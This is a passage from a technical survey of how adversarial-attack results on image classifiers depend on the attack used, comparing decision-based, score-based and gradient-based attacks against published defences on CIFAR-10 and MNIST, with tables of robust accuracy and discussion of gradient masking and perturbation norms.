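| SignHunter | Scores, cross-entropy | 50.9 | 56.1 | 61.9 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Square Attack | Scores, margin | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 69.0 |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 85.1 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 76.8 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
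| RayS | Labels | 54.0 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 |

Adversarial training and TRADES were slightly more accurate under RayS than under PGD, as expected, because RayS has less information. The other three models were 18, 26 and 28 percentage points less accurate under RayS than under 100-step PGD. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain gaps of this size. The three newer defences looked better than the two older ones under PGD, but all three were worse under RayS.

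The other two decision-based attacks would mostly have failed to reveal the problem. Sign-OPT left every model with at least 84% accuracy. HopSkipJumpAttack lowered accuracy clearly further than PGD only on the adversarial interpolation model, by about 5 percentage points.

Chen and Gu also measured the average L∞ distance from the test images to the closest boundary point that RayS found. It was 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES, but only 0.029 to 0.031 for the three newer models. This measure does not depend on the choice of budget, and it divides the models into the same two groups.

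### A misleading loss function

SignHunter and the Square Attack use no gradients from the model, but they also failed to reveal the weakness. In the table, SignHunter's results are close to those of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the Square Attack's almost equal those of PGD with the margin loss. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more than access to gradients.

Chen and Gu's explanation is that a loss can be a poor measure of how close an input is to becoming adversarial. Suppose two altered images both give the correct class a probability of 0.50. In the first, one rival class has 0.45. In the second, five rivals have 0.10 each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 for both, although the first image is much closer to changing label. The margin loss distinguishes these two images, but Chen and Gu argue that it fails on similar examples. RayS instead compares directions by their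 distance to the decision boundary, which is what the attacker wants to reduce.

Tests with AutoAttack support this explanation. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
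2. APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, also aimed at nine classes.
4. The Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps changes that improve the score, with 5,000 queries.

For logits sorted in decreasing order z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, with z_y for the correct class, the untargeted DLR loss is

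−(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

With logits of 9 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the next two, the loss is −5/8. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves it at −5/8, while the margin loss would change from −5 to −500. A defence therefore can't hide the gradient of this loss by rescaling its logits.

Croce and Hein tested the same five defences on the whole test set, and the next table gives their results. The budget was 8/255 (0.0314) for every model except TRADES, where it was 0.031.

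| Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | SENSE | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 55.3 | 56.6 | 64.4 | 71.4 |
| APGD, DLR, untargeted | 46.0 | 54.0 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| APGD, DLR, nine targets | 44.3 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 37.5 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 66.9 |
| AutoAttack | 44.0 | 53.1 | 34.2 | 36.6 | 36.5 |

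The three models that RayS flagged were even less robust under AutoAttack. Changing the loss removed 8 to 22 points of apparent robustness, and targeting each wrong class in turn removed about 12 more. Targeting probably helped because an untargeted attack keeps pushing towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even when another would be easier to reach within the perturbation budget.

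The published figures were therefore too high, as RayS had indicated, but RayS's own figures were still 8 to 10 points above AutoAttack's. A gradient-based attack with a better objective was enough to expose the weakness, so a gradient-free attack was not needed. The gap between RayS and AutoAttack on the adversarially trained model is less certain, because PGD left 50.6% accuracy in one study and APGD left 44.8% in the other, so the two teams may have used different versions of the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also found signs of gradient masking in feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, using a checklist based on the warning signs described earlier.

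### How reliable the alarm is

Croce and Hein's results can be used to check how reliably a gradient-free attack's success shows that a gradient-based attack is missing adversarial examples, although their gradient-free attack, Square, uses the model's scores and not just its decisions. Their main table contains 28 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget. Square beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss on seven of them, and on all seven a better attack found far more adversarial examples than that version of APGD did.

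In six of the seven cases, the designers' published accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points too high. In the seventh, the cross-entropy gradient was almost useless, but the designers had used a stronger attack and their figure was only 3 points too high. In one of the six, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 89.5% accuracy, the Square Attack left 35.8%, and APGD with the DLR loss left 0%.

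Four other models had published figures more than 10 points too high, but the Square Attack did not beat APGD on them. For two of these, APGD with the cross-entropy loss was already enough to expose the error. The other two had the same problem as feature scattering, though RayS did detect it in one of them, SENSE. A better result from the Square Attack than from APGD was thus nearly always a correct warning, but the absence of one was much less informative.

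### HopSkipJumpAttack on four kinds of model

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on MNIST models with four obstacles to a gradient-based attack. On the distilled network discussed earlier, HopSkipJumpAttack did about as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack once it had 10,000 to 50,000 queries.

The second defence, region-based classification, draws random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each one and returns the majority label. With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack fooled this model on 82% of images within an L∞ distance of 0.3 and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it was comparable to BPDA, the white-box method adapted to such defences.

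Chen and colleagues had to adapt the attack because randomness in the vote made the binary search unstable near the boundary. They stopped the search once it had narrowed to 1% of the line's length, which takes about 7 queries on MNIST instead of the default 15 for the L2 version. The attack also converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

The third model was adversarially trained. Within an L∞ distance of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, while BIM, which is PGD without a random starting point, succeeded on 7.4%. HopSkipJumpAttack left the model with an accuracy of 87.6%, close to the 88.5% that AutoAttack later left on what is probably the same network. MNIST models of this type are unusual, and the section on norms discusses them further.

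The fourth model had no gradient at all. It converted every pixel to 0 or 1 and passed the result to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between 0 and 1 at either 0.1 or 0.5:

| | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 96% | 94.5% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | About 96% of images within L2 distance 3 after 1,000 queries | Median distance 3 after 3,000 queries; 99% within 3 after 25,000 |
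| Boundary Attack | – | Median distance 5 after 25,000 queries |

The result for the lower cut-off is less impressive than it looks, because an L2 limit of 3 allows an attacker to switch on every black pixel. Turning a black pixel into a 1 takes a change of just over 0.1, so doing this to all 784 pixels of a completely black image would give a distance of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. With the higher cut-off, each switch takes a change of about 0.5, so a distance of 3 is enough for only about 36 pixels. The success rate there is evidence that the attack can follow a staircase-shaped boundary. On the other three models, the Boundary Attack did about as well as HopSkipJumpAttack in the L2 norm once it had enough queries, but on this one it remained far behind.

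Chen and colleagues conclude that masked gradients, random gradients and non-differentiable components do not stop their attack. The tests support this for MNIST, where images have only 784 coordinates. On the larger CIFAR-10 images in Chen and Gu's study, the five defended models kept between 14 and 26 percentage points more accuracy under the same attack than under RayS.

### Thirteen defences and the attacks that broke them

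In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Wieland Brendel, who co-invented the Boundary Attack, broke or substantially weakened thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. They recommend score-based and decision-based attacks when the loss function is hard to differentiate, but most of their final attacks used gradients.

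Tramèr and colleagues' clearest argument for gradient-free attacks concerns k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a defence that keeps the k largest activations in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps. The designers of k-WTA intended this to make gradients useless. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version and supported the claim with transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' biggest concern about this evaluation was that it lacked score-based and decision-based attacks.

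They plotted the difference between the top two logits along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the input. The gradient describes only the stretch the input is on. They therefore averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around the current input at each of 100 steps, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The attack computes 2 million gradients per image, more than the 1.2 million queries the Boundary Attack needed to converge on ResNet-50, so in this case a gradient-based attack required no less computation.

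Tramèr and colleagues conclude that gradient-free attacks can match or beat gradient-based ones, but their final attack on k-WTA uses gradients. Croce and Hein provide more direct evidence. On a k-WTA model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, the Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy, compared with 32.3% for the best gradient-based part of AutoAttack. FAB failed on every image. The complete AutoAttack left 18.5%, far more than the adapted attack by Tramèr and colleagues, though the two teams may not have tested identical models.

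Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the less likely classes, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 7% by running PGD with larger steps, more iterations and three repetitions, so most of the apparent robustness came from running PGD for too short a time. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which uses gradients but starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, then reduced accuracy to 5% in one run of 20 steps and to 0% after several runs.

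Yes-or-no answers also helped Tramèr and colleagues attack a defence that detects adversarial inputs. The detector rejects an input if its label is unstable under random noise, or if a gradient-based attack needs too many steps to change the label. To pass both tests, an adversarial input must be neither too close to the decision boundary nor too far from it. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to create an adversarial image that the network classified with high confidence, then ran a binary search on the line between that image and the original. If an image passed only the noise test, they moved it closer to the boundary, and if it passed only the gradient-based test, they moved it farther away. The search did not need the detector's gradient, which would have been difficult to compute.

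### Randomised defences can defeat the alarm

ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers tested it thoroughly, including with the Boundary Attack and a score-based attack, and it resisted both. Tramèr and colleagues note that both attacks do poorly against randomised defences in general. They combined BPDA with an average over 40 random draws at each step:

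| ME-Net model, CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | PGD with BPDA | Same, averaged over 40 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40% accuracy under attack, so the adversarially trained network was weaker with ME-Net than without it. The Boundary Attack had failed and so did not reveal this weakness.

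A randomised defence can make the Boundary Attack accept a step that usually fails or reject one that usually works. The attack also ends very close to the boundary, where the next random draw may restore the correct label. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomised defences for this reason. They adapted the Square Attack by averaging its loss over 20 passes and limited it to 1,000 iterations because the averaging takes more computation. On one randomised ensemble, the Square Attack left accuracy at 78.6%, while APGD with averaged gradients left it at 48.8%.

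Randomness can also make an attack look successful when it isn't. Tramèr and colleagues tried many random perturbations on a generative classifier, which judges how well each class explains an image. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand trials, but the classifier also mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when it received them repeatedly. At an error rate of 5%, sending the same image 14 times gives about an even chance of at least one wrong label. For a randomised model, an evaluator therefore has to test each adversarial example many times and compare its error rate with that of the original image. Tramèr and colleagues then applied PGD to the one part of the classifier's score that mattered and found perturbations that worked reliably.

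### Strong adversarially trained models

On models that don't mask their gradients, gradient-based attacks usually do better than attacks that use only the model's outputs. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget in Croce and Hein's main table, the Square Attack left accuracy 6 to 10 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The gap was larger on an adversarially trained ImageNet model with an L∞ budget of 4/255, where the Square Attack left 46.8% accuracy and AutoAttack 27.6%. Label-only attacks such as RayS get even less information than the Square Attack, but with eight times as many queries, RayS came within about 4 points of AutoAttack on TRADES.

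Attacks that transfer perturbations from a substitute model succeed much less often. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested four large, adversarially trained networks, two of them convolutional (ConvNeXt) and two transformers (Swin). AutoAttack succeeded on 26% to 28% of inputs. Two standard transfer attacks, MI-FGSM and TI-FGSM, succeeded on between 0.4% and 1.2%, so an evaluator who relied on them would have judged the networks almost perfectly robust.

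Rankings can also depend on the type of attack. The model that resisted AutoAttack best in that study was an ensemble of a robust network and a standard one, but it did worse against black-box attacks than the other leading models. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the standard network, which resembles the substitutes that attackers use.

### The dispute over which tests suffice

Researchers disagree about whether a decision-based attack should be a routine part of testing a defence. Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack as a sign of masking. Building on this, the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack, and checking that gradient-free attacks succeed less often than gradient-based ones. It lists the hard-label attack separately because a defence can block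 score-based attacks by thresholding its outputs. Chen and colleagues, like Chen and Gu, propose their own attacks as a first check on new defences.

As with defensive distillation, the main advantage of testing a model with a decision-based attack is that testers don't first have to work out why a gradient-based attack failed. RayS, which has no step size to tune, revealed weaknesses in three models that their designers had already tested with PGD.

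Tramèr and colleagues put more weight on attacks designed for the particular defence. They found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and concluded that such testing can't be automated. Nearly all of the designers had already tried to adapt an attack to their own defence, but they often used a complicated objective or reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the skill of the person adapting the attack, and designers have little incentive to break their own defences.

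Croce and Hein address the same problem with AutoAttack, a fixed procedure that needs no tuning, which they offer as a minimum test. They observe that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines had published unreliable figures. AutoAttack has become the usual standard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists more than 120 defended models with their accuracy under AutoAttack and, because an adapted attack may do better, the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

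An adapted attack reduced the accuracy of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, described in the first section, to about 50 percentage points below its accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so a gradient-free test had already been run and had missed the problem.

The case for adding a decision-based attack is weaker for a model already tested with AutoAttack than the RayS results alone suggest. All five of Chen and Gu's defences were less accurate under AutoAttack than under RayS, so the RayS results would not have cast doubt on AutoAttack's. But all four parts of AutoAttack rely on the model's scores or their gradients. A defence that rounds its scores or returns only a few fixed values could make all four fail without changing any labels. A decision-based attack is most useful against this type of defence, particularly when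 the evaluator can't remove the rounding.

Recent evaluations mostly focus on stronger gradient-based attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes PGD accuracy as the standard measure, warns that it depends heavily on the attack's settings, and presents AutoAttack as the remedy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not mask gradients because accuracy falls as PGD receives more steps or a larger budget, and it also reports results for AutoAttack. The falling accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because PGD with 100 steps also lowered accuracy further than PGD with 20 on all three models that RayS exposed.

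*Busting the Paper Ballot* found and bypassed gradient masking in its ballot classifiers without using a decision-based attack. One iterative attack left 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel by any amount, a warning sign described earlier. *Keep It Real* tested its compression-based defences with several adaptive attacks. The Hyperprior defence's accuracy collapsed, while two models that reconstruct images more realistically lost only a little. With a large budget of 16/255, an attack using gradients from a substitute for the compression step sometimes beat one using the true gradients, which suggests some masking at that budget.

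### What a failed decision-based attack can show

Several papers have used failed decision-based attacks as evidence that a defence is robust. *REGroup* (2020), which combines rankings from several generative classifiers, cites its accuracy under the Boundary Attack and two other gradient-free attacks as proof that it does not mask gradients. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) makes a similar argument for a malware detector. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 18.7% of inputs with an average of 1,923 queries, and the Square Attack on 24.3% with an average of 2,847. Gradient-based attacks had similar success rates, so the paper concludes that the robustness is genuine.

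That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The detector reduces the precision of its input features, and HopSkipJumpAttack's very short probes can have trouble with coarse inputs, as thermometer encoding showed. A low success rate might come from the defence or from this mismatch. Chen and Gu's results also suggest caution, because on SENSE, HopSkipJumpAttack left 66.6% accuracy and Sign-OPT 88.2%, while AutoAttack left 34.2%.

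*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several controls that make a failed attack more informative. The first is to run the same attack on a similar model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence that the defence works. The second is to double the number of iterations and check that the success rate stays the same. RayS passed a version of this test, since its results levelled off after about 10,000 iterations. The third is to compare attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is zero.

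The attack's record on trusted models also matters. On adversarial training and TRADES, robust accuracy under RayS was within 4 points of that under PGD. If RayS came similarly close to PGD on a new defence, with the same data, norm and query budget, PGD's estimate would be less likely to be 20 or 30 points above the true robust accuracy, because two very different searches would have to miss the same adversarial examples. Robust accuracy under Sign-OPT was 28 to 35 points higher than under PGD on the same two models, so its failure on a new defence would be almost no evidence of robustness.

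Even a strong attack that has converged gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, the designers also proved a lower bound of 93.32% under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.3. The model's accuracy on the test images was 93.97% under the Square Attack and 93.96% under the complete AutoAttack, so no future attack within that limit can lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

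## How the results depend on the norm

In a robustness test, an attack built to minimise one norm may find needlessly large perturbations in another. A model trained to resist perturbations in one norm may also resist them poorly in another. A single result can't distinguish a weakness of the attack from a weakness of the model, so researchers need several attacks in each norm.

Two standard inequalities limit how much a result in one norm implies about another. For a perturbation v with d coordinates, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives them as

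‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖∞ and ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂.

An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.3 has an L2 norm between 0.3 and 8.4 (0.3 × √784). A model that resists every perturbation up to 0.3 in the L∞ norm therefore also resists every perturbation up to 0.3 in the L2 norm, but it may fail just beyond that. It has no guarantee in the L0 norm, because turning one pixel from black to white is an L∞ change of 1.

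### Six MNIST models in three norms

Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on six MNIST classifiers. One was an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), and another was a CNN that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. The others were a nearest-neighbour classifier, the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and two versions of a new model called analysis by synthesis (ABS).

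ABS has a separate generative network for each digit, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). To classify an image x, the model searches for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, with a penalty for unusual values of z, and picks the digit with the best score. It tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit and refines the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score depends on the squared L2 distance between G(z) and x, so it changes gradually as x changes. Schott and colleagues used this to derive a guaranteed minimum L2 distance between a test image and any adversarial example. It averages 0.69 over the test images, assuming that the search finds the best z. The binarised version also rounds the pixels, and its guarantee averages 0.60.

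The next three tables give their full results. Each cell contains the median adversarial distance, followed by robust accuracy at an L2 norm of 1.5, an L∞ norm of 0.3 or 12 changed pixels. "Estimated" attacks compute gradients numerically from the model's scores. BIM takes repeated gradient steps, MIM adds momentum to them, and FGM is the L2 version of the single-step FGSM. Latent Descent, designed for ABS, moves the image towards the model's best drawing of another digit. An infinite distance (∞) means the attack failed on at least half of the images. The last row of each table uses the best attack for each image.

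| L2 attack | CNN | L∞-trained | Binarised CNN | Binarised ABS | Nearest neighbour | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1.1 / 14% | 3.7 / 94% | 1.4 / 38% | 2.5 / 86% | 5.4 / 90% | 4.6 / 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 / 96% | 5.4 / 96% | 3.4 / 92% | 5.6 / 89% | ∞ / 91% | 10.9 / 98% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 / 21% | 1.4 / 37% | 3.3 / 84% | 6.0 / 91% | 2.9 / 73% | 2.6 / 83% |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 / 91% | 1.9 / 71% | 1.9 / 71% | 3.1 / 87% | 3.5 / 89% | 4.8 / 94% |
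| FGM | 1.4 / 48% | ∞ / 96% | 1.4 / 50% | – | – | – |
| FGM, estimated | 1.4 / 42% | ∞ / 88% | 2.8 / 51% | 1.9 / 68% | 3.7 / 79% | 3.5 / 89% |
| DeepFool | 1.2 / 18% | 9.0 / 91% | 1.0 / 11% | – | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated | 1.3 / 30% | 5.1 / 90% | 0.9 / 5% | 1.4 / 41% | 1.6 / 55% | 2.4 / 83% |
| BIM | 1.1 / 13% | 4.8 / 88% | 1.0 / 11% | – | – | – |
| BIM, estimated | 1.1 / 37% | 3.4 / 88% | ∞ / 50% | 1.6 / 63% | 1.7 / 62% | 3.1 / 87% |
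| Latent Descent | – | – | – | 2.6 / 97% | – | 2.7 / 85% |
| All | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.9 / 3% | 1.3 / 39% | 1.5 / 53% | 2.3 / 80% |

| L∞ attack | CNN | L∞-trained | Binarised CNN | Binarised ABS | Nearest neighbour | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.08 / 0% | 0.39 / 92% | 0.44 / 85% | 0.49 / 88% | 0.42 / 78% | 0.34 / 73% |
| FGSM | 0.10 / 4% | 0.45 / 93% | 0.43 / 77% | – | – | – |
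| FGSM, estimated | 0.10 / 21% | 0.47 / 89% | 0.42 / 71% | 0.49 / 85% | 0.38 / 68% | 0.27 / 34% |
| DeepFool | 0.08 / 0% | 0.42 / 90% | 0.38 / 74% | – | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated | 0.09 / 0% | 0.53 / 90% | 0.37 / 67% | 0.46 / 78% | 0.21 / 26% | 0.27 / 39% |
| BIM | 0.08 / 0% | 0.36 / 90% | 0.36 / 70% | – | – | – |
| BIM, estimated | 0.08 / 37% | 0.46 / 89% | ∞ / 70% | 0.49 / 86% | 0.25 / 43% | 0.25 / 13% |
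| MIM | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 90% | 0.37 / 71% | – | – | – |
| MIM, estimated | 0.09 / 36% | 0.36 / 89% | ∞ / 69% | 0.46 / 85% | 0.19 / 26% | 0.26 / 17% |
| All | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 88% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.44 / 77% | 0.19 / 22% | 0.23 / 8% |

| L0 attack | CNN | L∞-trained | Binarised CNN | Binarised ABS | Nearest neighbour | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 44 / 91% | 13.5 / 56% | 44 / 88% | 158.5 / 96% | 161 / 88% | 182.5 / 95% |
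| Pointwise Attack | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% | 11 / 39% | 36.5 / 82% | 10 / 34% | 22 / 78% |
| All | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% | 11 / 38% | 36 / 82% | 10 / 34% | 22 / 78% |

The L∞-trained model keeps 88% accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 0% for the ordinary CNN. In the L2 norm, its median adversarial distance is 1.4, only slightly better than the ordinary CNN's 1.1. In the L0 norm, it is the weakest of the six models, with a median of 4 changed pixels against 9 for the ordinary CNN. Random salt-and-pepper noise changes its label with 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary CNN.

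Most gradient-based attacks missed the L2 weakness. BIM gave a median perturbation of 4.8 and DeepFool 9.0, and according to Schott and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues had themselves reported a median above 5. The table also suggests that masking affects this model in the L2 norm but not in the L∞ norm. In L2, both attacks found smaller perturbations with estimated gradients than with exact ones (3.4 against 4.8 for BIM, and 5.1 against 9.0 for DeepFool). In L∞, exact gradients gave the smaller median in all four pairs.

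### The two decision-based attacks in the L2 norm

The Boundary Attack minimises the L2 norm and the Pointwise Attack minimises the L0 norm, so the Boundary Attack should do better in the L2 table, and it does on four of the six models. On the ordinary CNN, for example, its median L2 norm is 1.2, compared with 3.4 for the Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise Attack changes few pixels but tends to change them a lot, and changing just nine pixels by 1 each gives an L2 norm of 3.

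On the L∞-trained model, the gap was much smaller (1.4 against 1.9), because changing very few pixels is enough to fool it. Both decision-based attacks beat every gradient-based attack on this model, and it was the only one on which the Boundary Attack had the lowest median of any single attack. DeepFool with estimated gradients was best on four of the others, so the Boundary Attack's success on the L∞-trained model is weak evidence of how it ranks in general.

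The order is reversed on the two binarised models, where the Pointwise Attack did better than the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack found medians of 3.3 and 6.0, the Pointwise Attack found 1.9 and 3.1, and the best attacks found 0.9 and 1.4. Gaussian noise reached 3.4 and 5.6, so the Boundary Attack barely improved on noise for one model and did worse than noise for the other. An evaluator using only the Boundary Attack would have measured the binarised CNN's accuracy as 84% at an L2 norm of 1.5, when its accuracy under all attacks combined was 3%.

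The attack fails because of the shape of the boundary. A binarised model's label depends only on which pixels lie above 0.5, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles. Suppose the attack has raised 20 black pixels above 0.5 and the label depends on all of them. To shrink the perturbation, the attack lowers these pixels until each lies just above 0.5, which puts the input in a corner of the adversarial region. A random sideways step has about a one-half chance of lowering each pixel, so all 20 stay above 0.5 about once in a million tries.

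Shortening the step doesn't help, because a corner has the same shape at every scale. The rule that aims for 50% successful sideways steps depends on the boundary looking flat up close. At a corner, the rule keeps shrinking the steps until the attack stops. In practice, the image can lose some flipped pixels without its label changing, so a step is more likely to succeed than in this example, but the attack still gets stuck far from the minimum. The Pointwise Attack avoids the problem by changing one pixel at a time. The Boundary Attack performed much worse than HopSkipJumpAttack on Chen and colleagues' binarised random forest, which has the same kind of boundary.

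These distances already include a correction in the attacker's favour. For both binarised models, Schott and colleagues reset every pixel in each adversarial example either to its original value or to 0.5, which makes the perturbation smaller without changing the label. After this step, a flipped pixel adds at most 0.5² to the squared distance, so a distance of 3.3 means that more than 40 pixels were flipped, and 6.0 means more than 140. A distance of 0.9 is enough to flip only three completely black pixels, but the Pointwise Attack needed 11 pixels to fool the same model, so the best L2 attacks probably flipped grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes, which are already close to 0.5.

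### A small change in the budget reverses a ranking

At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the L∞-trained model is 88% accurate and binarised ABS is 77% accurate. But binarised ABS has the larger median adversarial distance, 0.44 compared with 0.34, so at a budget of 0.35 its accuracy is still above 50% while the L∞-trained model's is below. Schott and colleagues call the L∞-trained model's lead at 0.3 an artefact of the threshold, because Mądry and colleagues had trained the model for exactly that budget.

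Rounding pixels to black or white gives a similar result without adversarial training. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't move a completely black or white pixel across the cut-off of 0.5. The attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and MNIST has few of them. The binarised CNN has the same L∞ median as the L∞-trained model, 0.34, but its accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is lower, at 64%.

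The ABS models did best in the L2 and L0 norms, but neither is strong in every norm. At an L2 norm of 1.5, ordinary ABS keeps 80% accuracy and binarised ABS keeps 39%. At an L∞ norm of 0.3, the figures are 8% and 77%. The drop for ordinary ABS is unsurprising, because the model compares images by L2 distance, and an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows L2 distances far beyond the median of 2.3 needed to fool it. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a usable gradient may have made ABS look better than it is. ABS also did poorly on harder images, classifying only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly in a preliminary test.

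### Threshold filters

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the masking in the L∞-trained model to its first layer. Nearly all the filters in that layer have very small weights. The three exceptions each have a single large weight, so they respond to one pixel at a time. In one of Mądry and colleagues' networks, all three have the form ReLU(α(x − β)), which stays at zero until the pixel's value x exceeds β. Two have a β of about 0.3, with α values of about 0.6 and 1.34. The third has a β of about 0.7 and an α of about 0.86. The table shows how the filter with α = 1.34 responds as an attacker brightens one black background pixel.

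| Pixel value x | 0 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise the pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at zero. The zero derivative correctly reflects that no permitted change to the pixel has any effect through this filter. PGD therefore gets a flat but smooth loss, and its L∞ result is reliable.

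An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, which raises the filter's output at each from 0 to 0.94. But at the original image the derivative is zero for every black pixel, so the gradient contains almost no information about which four to choose. PGD instead follows the weak gradient from the small-weight filters. If PGD spread the budget evenly over all 784 pixels, each would change by only 0.07, too little to activate any filter. To get pixels past the 0.3 threshold, it would have to concentrate the budget on 44 or fewer.

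The Pointwise Attack begins with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some black pixels white and activates their filters at once. It then only has to find which of those pixels it can restore. The Boundary Attack also starts far from the original image, where many filters are active. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images and found sharp steps. The decision-based attack had succeeded in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had searched.

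Starting far from the original image can help a gradient-based attack too. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the Brendel-Bethge attack does much better in L2 than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Threshold filters would explain this, since their derivative can be zero at the original image but useful on the decision boundary.

Schott and colleagues describe the L∞-trained model as overfitted to the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider "overfitted" somewhat unfair, because the model does what Mądry and colleagues trained it to do. They also reject an earlier explanation, that adversarial training simply makes gradients very small, because it doesn't explain why gradient-based attacks succeed in the L∞ norm.

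### Attack-by-attack results

Tramèr and Boneh then trained their own MNIST networks against each norm separately and against all three together. For the combined training, the "average" strategy uses perturbations from every norm, while the "maximum" strategy uses only the perturbation with the highest loss for each image. They tested the networks on 1,000 images with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2.

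For the L1 norm they designed SLIDE, a version of PGD. Plain L1 PGD is very slow because it changes only one coordinate per step, the one with the largest derivative. SLIDE changes a chosen share of the coordinates at once. The decision-based attacks were Boundary Attack++ (an early version of HopSkipJumpAttack) for L∞, the Pointwise Attack for L1 and the Boundary Attack for L2. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Under "All three norms", an image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

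| Training | L∞: PGD | L∞: Boundary Attack++ | L1: SLIDE | L1: Pointwise | L2: PGD | L2: Carlini-Wagner | L2: Boundary | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 91.1 | 98.5 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 43.5 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 0.4 |
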